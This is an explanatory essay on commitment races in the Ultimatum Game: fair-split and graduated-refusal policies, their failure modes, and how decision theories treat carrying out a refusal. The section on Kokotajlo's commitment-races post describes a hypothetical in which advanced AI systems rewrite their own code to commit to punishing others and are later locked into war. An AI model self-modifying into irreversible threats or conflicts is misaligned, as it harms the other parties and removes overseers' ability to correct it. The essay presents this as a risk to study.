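# Commitment races and the Ultimatum Game: how a fair-split commitment deters unfair demands, and where it fails

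## What are the Ultimatum Game and a commitment race?

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining game for two players. An experimenter puts up a sum of money, say $10, and one player, the proposer, names a division of it. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. The economist Werner Güth ran the first experiment on the game with the help of two students and published it in 1982 (Güth and Kocher 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*), and thousands of experiments have followed.

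In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the other has committed to. The Ultimatum Game is the simplest example of where that gain comes from.

The game is also a simplified version of haggling. *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a town with only one used car for sale and only one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value to divide, and any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner must choose between a tenth of the gain and no sale, like a responder offered $1 out of $10.

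### The standard solution

Suppose that each player cares only about its own money, that each knows this about the other, and that offers come in whole dollars. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. The last decision is the responder's. With $1 on the table, the responder chooses between $1 and nothing, and takes the $1. It would take any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can work this out in advance, so it only has to compare what each offer leaves over: $5 if it offers $5, $8 if it offers $2, $9 if it offers $1. It offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of $0 would leave the responder indifferent, and the theory allows either answer.)

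This result holds only under some notions of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. A strategy here is a complete plan, so the responder's strategy includes an answer to every possible offer, even those the proposer never makes.

Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer offers $5. If the proposer offered less, it would get nothing, and if it offered more, it would keep less than $5. The responder cannot get more than the $5 offered by changing its plan. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies when the responder accepts only $9 or more and the proposer offers $9, or when the two settle on $3. Güth and Kocher state the general result that for a pie of any size *p*, every division of *p* is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

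Subgame perfection, a stricter condition that the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out nearly all of these equilibria. It requires each player's plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, even from points that play never reaches. In the $5 equilibrium nobody offers $1, so the responder loses nothing by planning to refuse it, and Nash equilibrium allows that plan. Subgame perfection rules it out because the responder would be better off accepting $1 if it were offered. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in the course slides *Subgame Perfect Application*, describe the requirement as credibility in circumstances that never arise. In the equilibria that remain in the $10 game, the responder gets at most $1.

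The step that carries the weight is the assumption that the responder decides afresh once the offer is in. Grant that, and its threat to refuse is empty. (People in laboratories turn down low offers quite often, which is a large part of why the game became famous.)

### What changes when the responder can bind itself

Now suppose that before the proposer makes its offer, the responder visibly binds itself to refuse anything below $9. The proposer can offer $9 and keep $1, or offer less and get nothing. A self-interested proposer offers $9, so the responder gets nine tenths of the money by the same reasoning that earlier gave that share to the proposer.

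Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, work this out for a slightly different game, in which the players divide 12 euros and the proposer gets 2 euros if they fail to agree. In theory, the proposer should get all 12 euros if neither player can commit. If only the responder can commit, it should commit to accepting no less than 10 euros, the most it can demand without making the proposer better off with no agreement, and the proposer should agree.

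In the baseline game, the responder also fixes the smallest offer it will accept before the proposer moves, but the proposer doesn't see it. In theory, the proposer still takes the pie, as in the ordinary Ultimatum Game. The responder gains from committing first only when the proposer knows what the responder has fixed.

Schelling described the general idea before the experiments, arguing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he won't pay more doesn't help, because the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than it is worth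 to him. He now has no reason to go higher, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other. Whoever swerves loses, and if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. This gives that driver an advantage, because the other driver must now choose between swerving and crashing.

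Schelling argued that this works only if the other side sees the commitment and the commitment is hard to undo. If the other side doesn't see it, the party making it has given up flexibility for nothing. As for undoing it, the seller of the house might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Real commitments tend to be less binding than the bet. Union officials who persuade their members that they can get a $2 wage may lose their posts if they settle for $1.60. Management can see this, but neither side knows exactly how firmly the officials are committed.

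To set these difficulties aside, he imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the buyer wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Each side therefore tries to commit first. He then supposed that the two bargain by letter, and that a promise binds as soon as it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign incompatible promises, and the sale fails even though many prices would have suited them both.

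### When both sides commit at once

Bargaining by letter is similar to a game that the mathematician John Nash analysed in 1953. In the Nash demand game, each player names a share without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands fit within the sum available, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. With $10 at stake, players who demand $5 each get $5 each, and players who demand $9 and $1 get those amounts, but if they demand $9 and $5, both get nothing.

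Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium, since asking for more would break the deal and asking for less would give money away. If shares can be any fraction of a dollar, there are infinitely many of these equilibria. Nash knew this and called it troublesome. He smoothed the payoffs so that demands adding up to slightly more than $10 still paid something, then shrank the smoothing towards zero. Only the symmetric equilibrium survived, which gives each player $5. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that a suitably asymmetric smoothing selects any other efficient division that leaves both players something, in the same way. So the equal split comes from symmetric smoothing, and the rules of the demand game alone don't determine who gets what. Demanding $9 is the right choice if the other player demands $1, but it forfeits $5 if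 the other player demands $5.

Chlaß and Miettinen note that letting both players of an Ultimatum Game commit simultaneously turns its first stage into essentially a Nash demand game. But the proposer still makes an offer after both commitments are public, so an uncommitted proposer can see what the responder insists on, offer exactly that, and keep the rest. Committing can only take this option away. They conclude that a proposer with the slightest doubt about the responder's commitment should make none, and that the responder, predicting this, should again commit to 10 of the 12 euros. The proposer ends up with the worst deal it would accept because it sensibly adapts to the responder's commitment.

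### The race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, Kokotajlo (2019) presented this pattern as a general worry. His argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers do. He means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history, such as whether their current options result from someone's malicious behaviour. If a proposer has bound itself to offer no more than $1, such an agent accepts the $1 because the alternative is nothing, regardless of how the situation arose.

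These agents are bullies, in his terms, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives other agents have set up. When two of them meet, each has a reason to commit before the other decides, because the first to commit can bully the other, which will adapt to the commitment.

We rarely see this in everyday life, because reputation usually matters more than any single encounter. Even a pure consequentialist won't give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if doing so will bring more bullies tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or the reputational effects weak enough. He also thinks repeated play is not a sure remedy, citing the folk theorem, the result that repeated games can have a very wide range of equilibria, including lopsided ones.

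So far the race only decides who gets the larger share, but it becomes more dangerous when agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing a gain that doesn't always give the same result. When the systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Neither set out to take more than its fair share, so the example is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape the race by committing to fairness.

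Kokotajlo argues that even very clever agents could make disastrous commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before they have finished thinking. An agent would choose its commitment more wisely if it waited and learned more, but the other side may commit in the meantime. Both would be better off if both thought for longer, yet each is individually better off committing early. He thinks threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people because people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program can bind itself by altering its code.

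Kokotajlo doesn't prove any of this. He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and says at the end of the post that he isn't certain the problem is a big one. He also gives no model for predicting how early agents would commit or how often they would clash. The core of the argument does seem sound for agents that fit his definition, and it shows that committing early benefits an agent because another agent later yields.

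### What "first" means

In a commitment race, an agent moves "second" if it takes the other's position as given and adapts to it, even if the other hasn't physically done anything yet. The order therefore doesn't depend on clock time. As Kokotajlo explains it, each agent learns about the other along its own subjective timeline, making choices as it goes, and yields at any point to whatever commitments it has learned about by then.

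Arbital describes a proposer who can run the responder's program to see how it would answer each possible offer. The proposer finds that the program refuses everything below $9, so it offers $9. Although the proposer acted before the responder had received an offer, the responder effectively moved first, because the proposer predicted its policy and adapted to it. The same logic explains Schelling's observation about bargaining by letter, that a party who cannot receive mail may have the advantage if the other side knows this. No letter can deter that party from signing its own commitment, so knowing less can have the same effect as moving earlier.

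If each side can predict the other, it is unclear what it means to commit first. The Arbital article calls this "precommitment warfare", in which neither side has an obvious way to bind itself "logically first". It also suggests considering a responder that can rewrite itself, while the proposer watches, into an agent that accepts only $9. The responder would do this because it expects the proposer to then offer $9, so it has no reason to rewrite itself if it knows the proposer won't.

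The same goes for a responder who faces a greedy proposer. This suggests replacing the race to commit with a standing fair-split policy of accepting fair divisions and refusing unfair ones often enough that demanding them gains nothing. If a proposer who claims $9 will be refused so often that they can expect less than $5 on average, making that claim early doesn't help them. Does such a policy remove the advantage of committing first, or do the parties then race to make each other adapt to their own policy and their own idea of a fair split?

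## How does a fair-split policy make an unfair demand unprofitable?

The simplest fair-split policy is hard refusal, in which the responder accepts any demand up to the proposer's fair share and refuses anything higher. If the responder thinks the proposer's fair share is $5 of the $10, a proposer who knows the policy does best to demand exactly $5, as in the $5 Nash equilibrium. Committing to demand $9 doesn't help, however early the proposer does it, because the responder still refuses and the proposer gets nothing.

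Rejecting every offer below the fair share works well when both sides agree on what the fair share is. When they disagree, even slightly, it can lose them the whole sum. In Arbital's example, the responder thinks its fair share is $5 and the proposer thinks it is $4.99. If the proposer offers $4.99 in good faith and the responder rejects it, together they lose $10 over a difference of one cent.

This could easily happen in the used-car sale. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so an equal split means a price of $6,500, but the owner can't see the buyer's figure. If the owner guesses $8,200 and asks for $6,600, a buyer who practises hard refusal walks away, and the two lose a $3,000 gain over a $100 disagreement.

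A responder who accepts every offer avoids that, but a proposer who predicts this will demand $9. The responder needs a policy that accepts most slightly unfair offers but gives the proposer no reason to make them.

### Graduated refusal

Arbital credits a solution to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written extensively about decision theory. The responder accepts unfair demands only some of the time, choosing how often so that the proposer gains nothing on average by demanding more than a fair share.

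Write *d* for the demand, *F* for the demander's fair share and *p* for the probability that the responder accepts. A refused demander gets nothing, so on average it gets *p* × *d*. By asking for its fair share it could have had *F* for certain. The unfair demand is therefore the worse choice whenever *p* × *d* is less than *F*, which is the same as

*p* < *F*/*d*.

The responder also gains something each time it accepts, so it sets *p* as high as this condition allows, just under *F*/*d*. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. (It could roll a six-sided die and refuse on a one, then refuse very slightly more often than that.)

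The table applies the formula to four demands. The figures are calculated from the limit *F*/*d* itself, so the true acceptance rates for the unfair demands are slightly lower. The expected waste is the average amount that neither player gets because the deal fails.

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
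| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | about $3.33 | about $1.67 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | just under $5 | about $2.14 | about $2.86 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | about $0.56 | about $4.44 |

The waste comes almost entirely out of the responder's share. Facing a $6 demand, the responder expects $1.67 less than it would get from a fair split, while the proposer loses almost nothing. The policy still deters unfair demands, because deterrence only requires that the proposer not gain from them. A proposer who can work out the third column has no reason to demand more than the fair split in the first row, which gives the responder $5.

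If someone makes an unfair demand anyway, perhaps through an honest mistake, graduated refusal wastes much less money than hard refusal. For a $6 demand, the average loss is $1.67 instead of $10. In the car sale, the owner who asks for $6,600 would gain $1,600, but the buyer thinks a gain of $1,500 is fair. The buyer can therefore accept with a probability just under 15/16, so the sale goes through about 94% of the time.

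Once the proposer has demanded $6, the responder still earns less by following the policy than by giving in. Accepting would bring $4 for certain, while the policy brings $3.33 on average. Why a rational responder would give up those 67 cents is a separate problem.

This calculation doesn't depend on when anyone committed. A proposer who locked in a $9 demand last year has the same chance of acceptance, about 5/9, as one who thinks of it on the spot, and the same expected payoff, just under $5. So a best-responder, an agent that predicts the other side's policy and picks whatever pays most against it, gains nothing by hurrying to commit. A fixed demander would ask for $9 regardless, and the responder would then get the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

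### When a refused demander still gets something

In the Ultimatum Game a refusal leaves the demander with nothing. Elsewhere it often has something to fall back on, and the responder has to allow for that. Let *t* be what the demander gets if the other side refuses and *g* what it gets if its demand is met. It then expects *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *t*, and this is less than *F* when

*p* < (*F* − *t*)/(*g* − *t*).

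With *t* = 0 and *g* = *d*, the condition reduces to the earlier one.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, illustrated an earlier version of the idea with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating in every round therefore gives each player 12, and defecting in every round gives each 8. One player insists on defecting in a single round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 14 and the second 9. If the second player refuses, both defect in every round and get 8 each.

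Here the fair payoff is 12, the demand is worth 14 and the refusal payoff is 8, so the limit on the acceptance probability is (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), or two thirds. A player who forgot the refusal payoff and used 12/14 would accept 86% of the time. The demander would then expect about 13.1, so the unfair demand would earn more than the fair 12.

Yudkowsky's own proposal in 2013 was to accept some bargains that fall short for both players, such as 10 for oneself and 11 for the other, but refuse any that gives the other player more than 12. A commenter under the post suggested a lottery instead. If the other player thinks it fair to take 13 and leave 11, the first player accepts 80% of the time. Each gets 8 if there is no deal, so the other player expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and the first player expects 10.4. Both do better on average than with 10 and 11.

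Yudkowsky also warned that selling a buyer only half as many paperclips, at a lower and less fair price, is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer next door and end up with the full number for less money in total. A more attractive alternative raises *t* in the formula, and as *t* rises towards *F*, the permitted acceptance rate falls towards zero.

The same thing happens when a refused demander can simply try again. Suppose the proposer can open with a $9 demand and, if the responder refuses, come back with a fair split. Its refusal payoff is then $5, equal to its fair share, so the limit is zero and the responder must turn down every opening demand above $5. If it accepted 5/9 of the time out of habit, the proposer would expect about $7.22. The Ultimatum Game avoids this problem only because its rules forbid a second offer. (The correction can also go the other way. If a refusal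 actively hurts the demander, like a crash in Chicken, *t* is negative and the responder can give in far more often.)

### Why the probability must be strictly lower

The commenter's lottery left the demander with exactly its fair payoff. Another reader objected that this was exploitable, since asking for too much hurts the other player but not the demander. The commenter answered that the demander doesn't gain by it either, but conceded that one could reduce the demander's payoff slightly.

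There is a strong case for accepting a $6 demand with probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, a proposer expects $5 whether it demands $5 or $6, so it has no financial reason to prefer the fair split. Another commenter imagined "pirates", agents that maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing the option that is worst for the other side. If the responder set its acceptance probabilities so that every unfair demand also earned the proposer an expected $5, a pirate would demand $9, because it would still expect $5 while the responder's expected payoff would fall from $5 to 56 cents.

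Any penalty, however small, is enough to stop a pirate. Deterring an agent that places some positive value on the other side's loss takes a penalty larger than that value. Even without malice, a small error in predicting the responder can tip an indifferent proposer either way.

The penalty should also grow with the demand. Suppose every demand above $5 earned the proposer an expected $4.99. A proposer already set on asking for more than $5 would then lose nothing more by asking for $9, though the difference would matter a lot to the responder. If the expected payoff instead keeps falling as the demand rises, the proposer has a reason to ask for less.

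Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash* includes both points in a lesson that teaches children to divide 12 "jellychips". Six each is fair. A child offered five should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, and a child offered four should accept with a probability slightly further below 6/8. The teachers insist that the rule "isn't about retaliation". An unfair offer could be an honest mistake, and a child who receives one shouldn't try to destroy everything the other child hoped to gain. The rule is meant to keep either child from gaining by distorting its own estimate of what is fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that restates the rule for $10, quotes the lesson at length.

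The responder refuses a $9 demand more often than a $6 one because the proposer gains more from each acceptance, so it takes more refusals to bring the proposer's average below $5. The falling acceptance rates don't reflect growing anger, since the proposer's expected loss barely changes from one unfair demand to the next. A responder who wanted revenge would refuse every unfair demand to leave the proposer with well below $5.

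### Arbital's curve

Arbital gives a formula that meets these requirements. If the proposer offers *q*, and *q* is less than $5, the responder accepts with probability

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The proposer keeps 10 − *q*, so the expression in brackets is *F*/*d* again. Raising a number below 1 to a power slightly above 1 makes it slightly smaller, which keeps the probability under the limit. For an offer of $4 the formula gives about 0.832. The proposer then expects about $4.99 and the responder about $3.33. (Arbital rounds the probability to 83%, which gives $4.98 and $3.32.)

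By the same formula, the proposer can expect about $4.98 from demanding $7 and $4.97 from demanding $9. So the expected penalties for demanding $6, $7 and $9 are roughly one, two and three cents.

The exponent determines how harsh the policy is. An exponent of 1 leaves the proposer indifferent between a fair and an unfair demand. With an exponent of 2, the responder accepts a $6 demand only 69% of the time, so the proposer expects $4.17, and the expected waste is $3.06 instead of $1.67. A very large exponent is practically the same as always refusing unfair demands. The argument gives no particular reason to choose 1.01, the example Arbital offers, and according to the article, nobody has derived a formal solution for two agents who both reason this way.

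It matters that the responder always accepts a fair offer. A commenter under *Probabilistic Negotiation* wondered why a responder who can publish any acceptance curve should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another reader worked out that the proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds of the money. But the responder would accept that offer only four times in nine, so it would expect about $2.96, less than the $5 it could get by asking for half.

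A greedy responder has a better option than squaring. It can declare that the proposer's fair share is $1, accept offers of $9, and apply graduated refusal to anything less. A proposer who merely best-responds will then offer $9. The formula works equally well for any value of *F*, so it doesn't stop a responder from choosing a value that suits itself, and the proposer has to provide that check.

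### When the responder demands too much

Suppose the responder refuses anything below $6, and the proposer thinks $5 each is fair. The proposer can apply the same policy to the responder's demand by offering $6 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offering $5, which the responder turns down. The responder then expects just under $5, less than it would have got by accepting an even split. The proposer expects about $3.33. These figures match the $6 row of the table, with the players' roles swapped.

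Arbital considers a responder who accepts only $9. The proposer could offer $5. It could also offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which leaves the responder with an average of $4.50. Elsewhere the article allows the proposer to offer $9 up to 55% of the time, just under the limit of 5/9.

The $4.50 figure assumes that the responder refuses the $1. If it says it will accept only $9 but takes the $1 when offered it, it averages half of $9 plus half of $1, or $5, so it loses nothing by making the demand. In the general condition, the refusal payoff is now $1, so the proposer must offer $9 with a probability below (5 − 1)/(9 − 1), or one half. A proposer who doubts that the responder means what it says should make the fallback offer $0.

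### What the demander values

The calculations so far have used dollars, which assumes that the demander cares only about its average winnings. If the demander likes or dislikes gambling, the formula should use its utility instead. Utility assigns each outcome a number that reflects how strongly the demander wants it, including its attitude to risk.

If a proposer values *x* dollars at *x* squared, $5 is worth 25 to it and $6 is worth 36. If the responder accepts a $6 demand 5/6 of the time, the demand is worth 30 on average, so this proposer will choose it over a fair split worth 25. To deter the demand, the responder must accept it with a probability below 25/36, or about 69%. For a $9 demand, the limit is 25/81, or about 31%, compared with 56% for a proposer that values every dollar equally.

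A cautious proposer, which values *x* dollars at the square root of *x*, is easier to deter. The responder can accept its $6 demand up to 91% of the time and still deter it. A responder that considers only expected dollars therefore refuses cautious proposers more often than necessary and fails to deter risk-seeking ones.

For utilities of this form, the correction is the same as changing the exponent in Arbital's curve. An exponent of 2 leaves a proposer with squared utility exactly indifferent between fair and unfair demands, so deterring it takes a slightly higher exponent. An exponent of 1.01 fails to deter proposers with more than a very slight taste for risk.

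*On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how people respond to known acceptance probabilities. In the study, 634 students at three Chinese universities divided 200 points with a computer in each of 200 rounds. The computer accepted an offer of 50 points 44% of the time, 100 points 55% of the time, 150 points 70% of the time and 200 points always. About two thirds of the students saw these probabilities on the screen each time they chose. The lowest offer had the highest expected payoff, 66 points against 55 for an offer of 100. Even so, the students who saw the probabilities offered 74 points on average, and still offered 72 in the last 50 rounds.

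A separate test with lotteries classed 54% of all the students as seriously risk-averse and 10% as risk-seeking. The seriously risk-averse students made significantly higher offers. About half the students failed a simple test of handling probabilities, and they also made significantly higher offers.

The experiment doesn't show that a fair-split policy would deter anyone, because the computer's probabilities rewarded low offers, whereas a fair-split policy penalizes them. But students who could see the odds often passed up a sixth of their expected winnings, so a penalty of one cent in $5 seems unlikely to change their offers. A responder who faces humans should penalize unfair offers by a much wider margin than Arbital's curve does, even though most people's caution works in the responder's favour.

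A commenter under *Probabilistic Negotiation* made a related objection. A calculating proposer will offer no more to a responder that uses graduated refusal than to one that flatly refuses anything below half. Graduated refusal also encourages an over-optimistic proposer to offer too little in the hope of getting lucky. Both points seem right. Flat refusal is the stronger deterrent, but graduated refusal can still save some deals when an unfair demand comes anyway. The better choice for a responder depends on whether it expects to meet more proposers who honestly disagree about what is fair or more who gamble on low offers.

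### What the demander can see

Refusing unfair offers deters them only if the proposer can foresee the refusal. Otherwise, the offer stays the same and the responder just loses money. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) reviews models that try to explain how people came to refuse unfair offers. In two of them, refusing never benefits the responder, and the habit survives only because random mutation keeps bringing it back. In a third, by Nowak and colleagues, refusing does benefit the responder, because one that accepts less than others do can end up with lower offers if proposers can find out how little it will accept.

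A responder can announce its policy to the proposer. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss before a performance review how the result would affect their chance of staying. The employee would certainly stay after the top rating, and would stay with 90% probability after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed.

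This is a single case, and we can't tell whether the schedule affected the rating. Nobody quantified how much the boss valued each outcome, so nobody could check whether 90% was low enough to deter. The boss also didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to make it verifiable, but the company didn't think that was necessary. Verification matters more when the sides trust each other less, because a proposer who can't check the roll can't tell whether a responder really refuses one time in six or only says so.

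Even if some responders are known to refuse, the proposer may not know whether it is facing one of them. Suppose a share *s* of responders are yielding responders, who accept any offer better than nothing, and the proposer can't tell them from the rest. If the rest accept a demand *d* with probability *p*, the demand is worth *d* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*) on average. To keep this below *F*, they need

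*p* < (*F*/*d* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

If no responders always yield, they can accept a $7 demand with a probability of at most 5/7, or about 0.71. If one responder in five always yields, the limit for the others falls to 0.64, because they have to refuse more often to make up for those who never refuse. They then expect about $1.93 from a $7 demand instead of $2.14.

Once the yielding share reaches 5/7, the limit is zero, and a $7 demand brings at least $5 on average even if everyone else refuses every time. The threshold is lower for larger demands. For a $9 demand it is 5/9, so if 60% of responders yield, the proposer can expect at least $5.40 from demanding $9, while the others could still deter a $7 demand.

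Arbital works through a milder case in which some responders are "doves". Suppose an ordinary responder accepts an offer of $3 with 70% probability. The proposer keeps $7 if the offer is accepted, so it expects $4.90, ten cents less than its fair share of $5. A dove accepts the same offer with 90% probability, which raises the proposer's expected gain to $6.30, $1.40 more than from an ordinary responder. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer averages more than $5 and should offer $3 to everybody.

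Arbital's own curve is even more fragile. It accepts a $3 offer about 71% of the time, so the proposer earns on average less than two cents below what a fair offer would bring, and about one dove in 78 responders would make the $3 offer profitable. The curve's gentle slope keeps waste low, but it also means the policy can tolerate very few softer responders. A comment under Yudkowsky's post makes the general point that the slope has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make exploitation worthwhile.

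Arbital suggests that this may be why people are harsher than the curve. In the figures it reports, human responders accepted an offer of $3 only 45% of the time, so demanding $7 earned an average of $3.15. Rejecting offers that often would make sense among people who expect proposers to look for doves, but the acceptance rates alone can't show that this is the reason.

As long as other responders refuse unfair offers often enough, proposers make fair offers to everyone, so a yielding responder gets $5 without ever losing money by refusing. In a large population where proposers can't single anyone out, one responder's policy has almost no effect on the offers it receives. A responder that refuses unfair offers could therefore avoid an occasional loss by yielding instead. If enough responders switch for this reason, unfair demands become profitable.

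## Why would a rational responder carry out the refusal, even against someone who committed first?

Suppose a responder that practises graduated refusal is offered $4, and its die roll comes up "refuse". Refusing now costs it $4 and gains it nothing, because the proposer has already made the offer and no reply can improve it. If the policy was meant to deter low offers, it has already failed on this occasion. The responder therefore seems to have good reason to ignore the roll and take the money.

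People often defend such refusals on grounds of reputation, since a responder who turns down $4 today may get $5 tomorrow. This defence fails in the Ultimatum Game because the players meet only once. A commenter under *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a post that tries to derive an even split from rational choice, imagined people playing unobserved through online accounts whose names change after every round. Would a responder still turn down one cent in that setting?

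An outside enforcer, like the third party in Schelling's house bet, would also remove the puzzle, because accepting would then cost the responder more than refusing. As the post points out, a responder can't get the same effect by promising to throw away its own money if it accepts, because after accepting it would have no reason to keep the promise. The puzzle remains for a responder with no reputation to protect and nobody to hold it to its policy.

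### How three decision theories treat the refusal

A decision theory describes how an agent should choose, and the main theories differ on what the agent should compare. In causal decision theory, which Arbital describes as the academic standard, the agent compares what each act would cause. Accepting would get the responder $4 and refusing would get it nothing, so it should accept. It should accept $1 for the same reason, which leads back to the standard solution.

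An agent following evidential decision theory judges each act by how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed that act. This theory disagrees with causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is in them. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

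An evidential responder also accepts the $4. Agents that refuse low offers tend to receive better ones, but this responder has already seen its offer, so its answer can't be evidence about what the offer is. Arbital compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the player can see the money before choosing.

Logical decision theory is a family of theories that Yudkowsky and others developed partly in response to such problems. An agent that follows one of these theories treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others can also work through. If the proposer predicted how the responder would answer a $4 offer, it did so by following the same reasoning that the responder follows now, either in a simulation or in outline. The conclusion of that reasoning therefore determines both whether the responder takes the $4 and what the proposer expected when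 it chose the offer.

That isn't quite enough, because a responder that has seen the $4 offer could still treat it as settled. The updateless versions of the theory fix this. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which offer it would get. It knows the $4 offer is real, but it doesn't use that knowledge to reconsider the policy.

Some numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose some proposers can read each responder's policy and choose the best reply, while the rest demand $6 whatever happens. A yielding responder gets $1 from a best-responder and $4 from a fixed demander. A responder that uses graduated refusal gets $5 from a best-responder and about $3.33 from a fixed demander. If half the proposers are fixed demanders, yielding brings $2.50 on average and graduated refusal brings about $4.17. Yielding is the better policy only if more than six in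 seven proposers are fixed demanders. (For hard refusal, the break-even point is one in two.)

An updateless responder counts both the 67 cents that the policy loses on a $4 offer and the extra $4 that it earns from every proposer who anticipates the policy. A causal or evidential responder that has already been offered the $4 counts only the loss.

The same weighing can favour giving in. A commenter under *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* described a "5%-Bot", a proposer that always offers 5% without any thought. No policy of the responder's could have changed that offer, so even an updateless responder should accept if it knows it is facing this bot.

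People seem to make a similar distinction. Arbital reports that they accept $2 out of $10 far more often when they know the experimenter barred the proposer from offering more. The money is the same either way, so a simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain the difference. An updateless responder would behave like this, because refusing can't draw out an offer the rules forbid. But someone who merely resents stingy proposers would too, so we can't infer from this finding how people reason.

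Updateless reasoning also doesn't explain why a responder shouldn't hold out for more than $5, since the argument for refusing $4 also supports refusing $8. In Arbital's analysis, a responder that looks for the most profitable policy will reject anything below $9 when facing a causal proposer that can predict its behavior.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* tries to fill this gap with a symmetry argument. Your opponent has probably reasoned much as you have, so if you commit to demanding nearly everything in either role, you will both get nothing, whereas if you commit to an even split, you will agree. This is plausible for two copies of the same agent, but for different agents it assumes that both regard the even split as the obvious choice. That assumption is a claim about fairness that doesn't follow from the decision theory.

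### Why an earlier commitment earns nothing extra

In a comment under *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky applied the policy to Kokotajlo's worry. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents that "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. He would respond to a demand for $6 with graduated refusal, even if the other side had committed first.

A proposer gains by committing early only if the responder adjusts to the commitment, and a fair-split responder doesn't. The responder can even start applying its policy after the proposer has committed, provided the proposer could have predicted that it would.

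Graduated refusal removes the reward for committing early, but it can deter only proposers who know this. Suppose a proposer locks in a $9 demand because it believes that four in five responders will yield and that the rest use graduated refusal. It expects about $8.20. In fact, every responder uses graduated refusal, so the proposer averages just under $5. It gains nothing by committing early, as Yudkowsky's argument implies, but it loses almost nothing compared with a fair split, and the responders average 56 cents each.

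A proposer might learn that the responder refuses unfair demands by reading its code or published policy, or from experience with similar agents. It might also work out that any careful reasoner would adopt this policy. If the proposer can't find out in any of these ways, the policy can't influence the demand, and the responder is in the same position as someone facing the 5%-Bot. This is most difficult for an agent that has never announced a policy and starts to think about the problem only when the demand arrives, because its case for refusing depends on how likely the proposer was to anticipate an agent like it.

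If a responder gave in to every demander that can't respond to incentives, clever proposers could exploit it. A proposer could rewrite itself as a simple program that only offers $1, then present itself as a 5%-Bot. Arbital's answer is to consider where the demander came from. A farmer should still harvest a field with a disappointing yield, because nobody set the yield in the hope that the farmer would accept it. But if somebody designed a robot to insist on $9, the responder should refuse it often enough to make building such robots unprofitable, because the designer could have responded to that policy even though the robot can't. The responder therefore has to care how its options arose, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists don't do.

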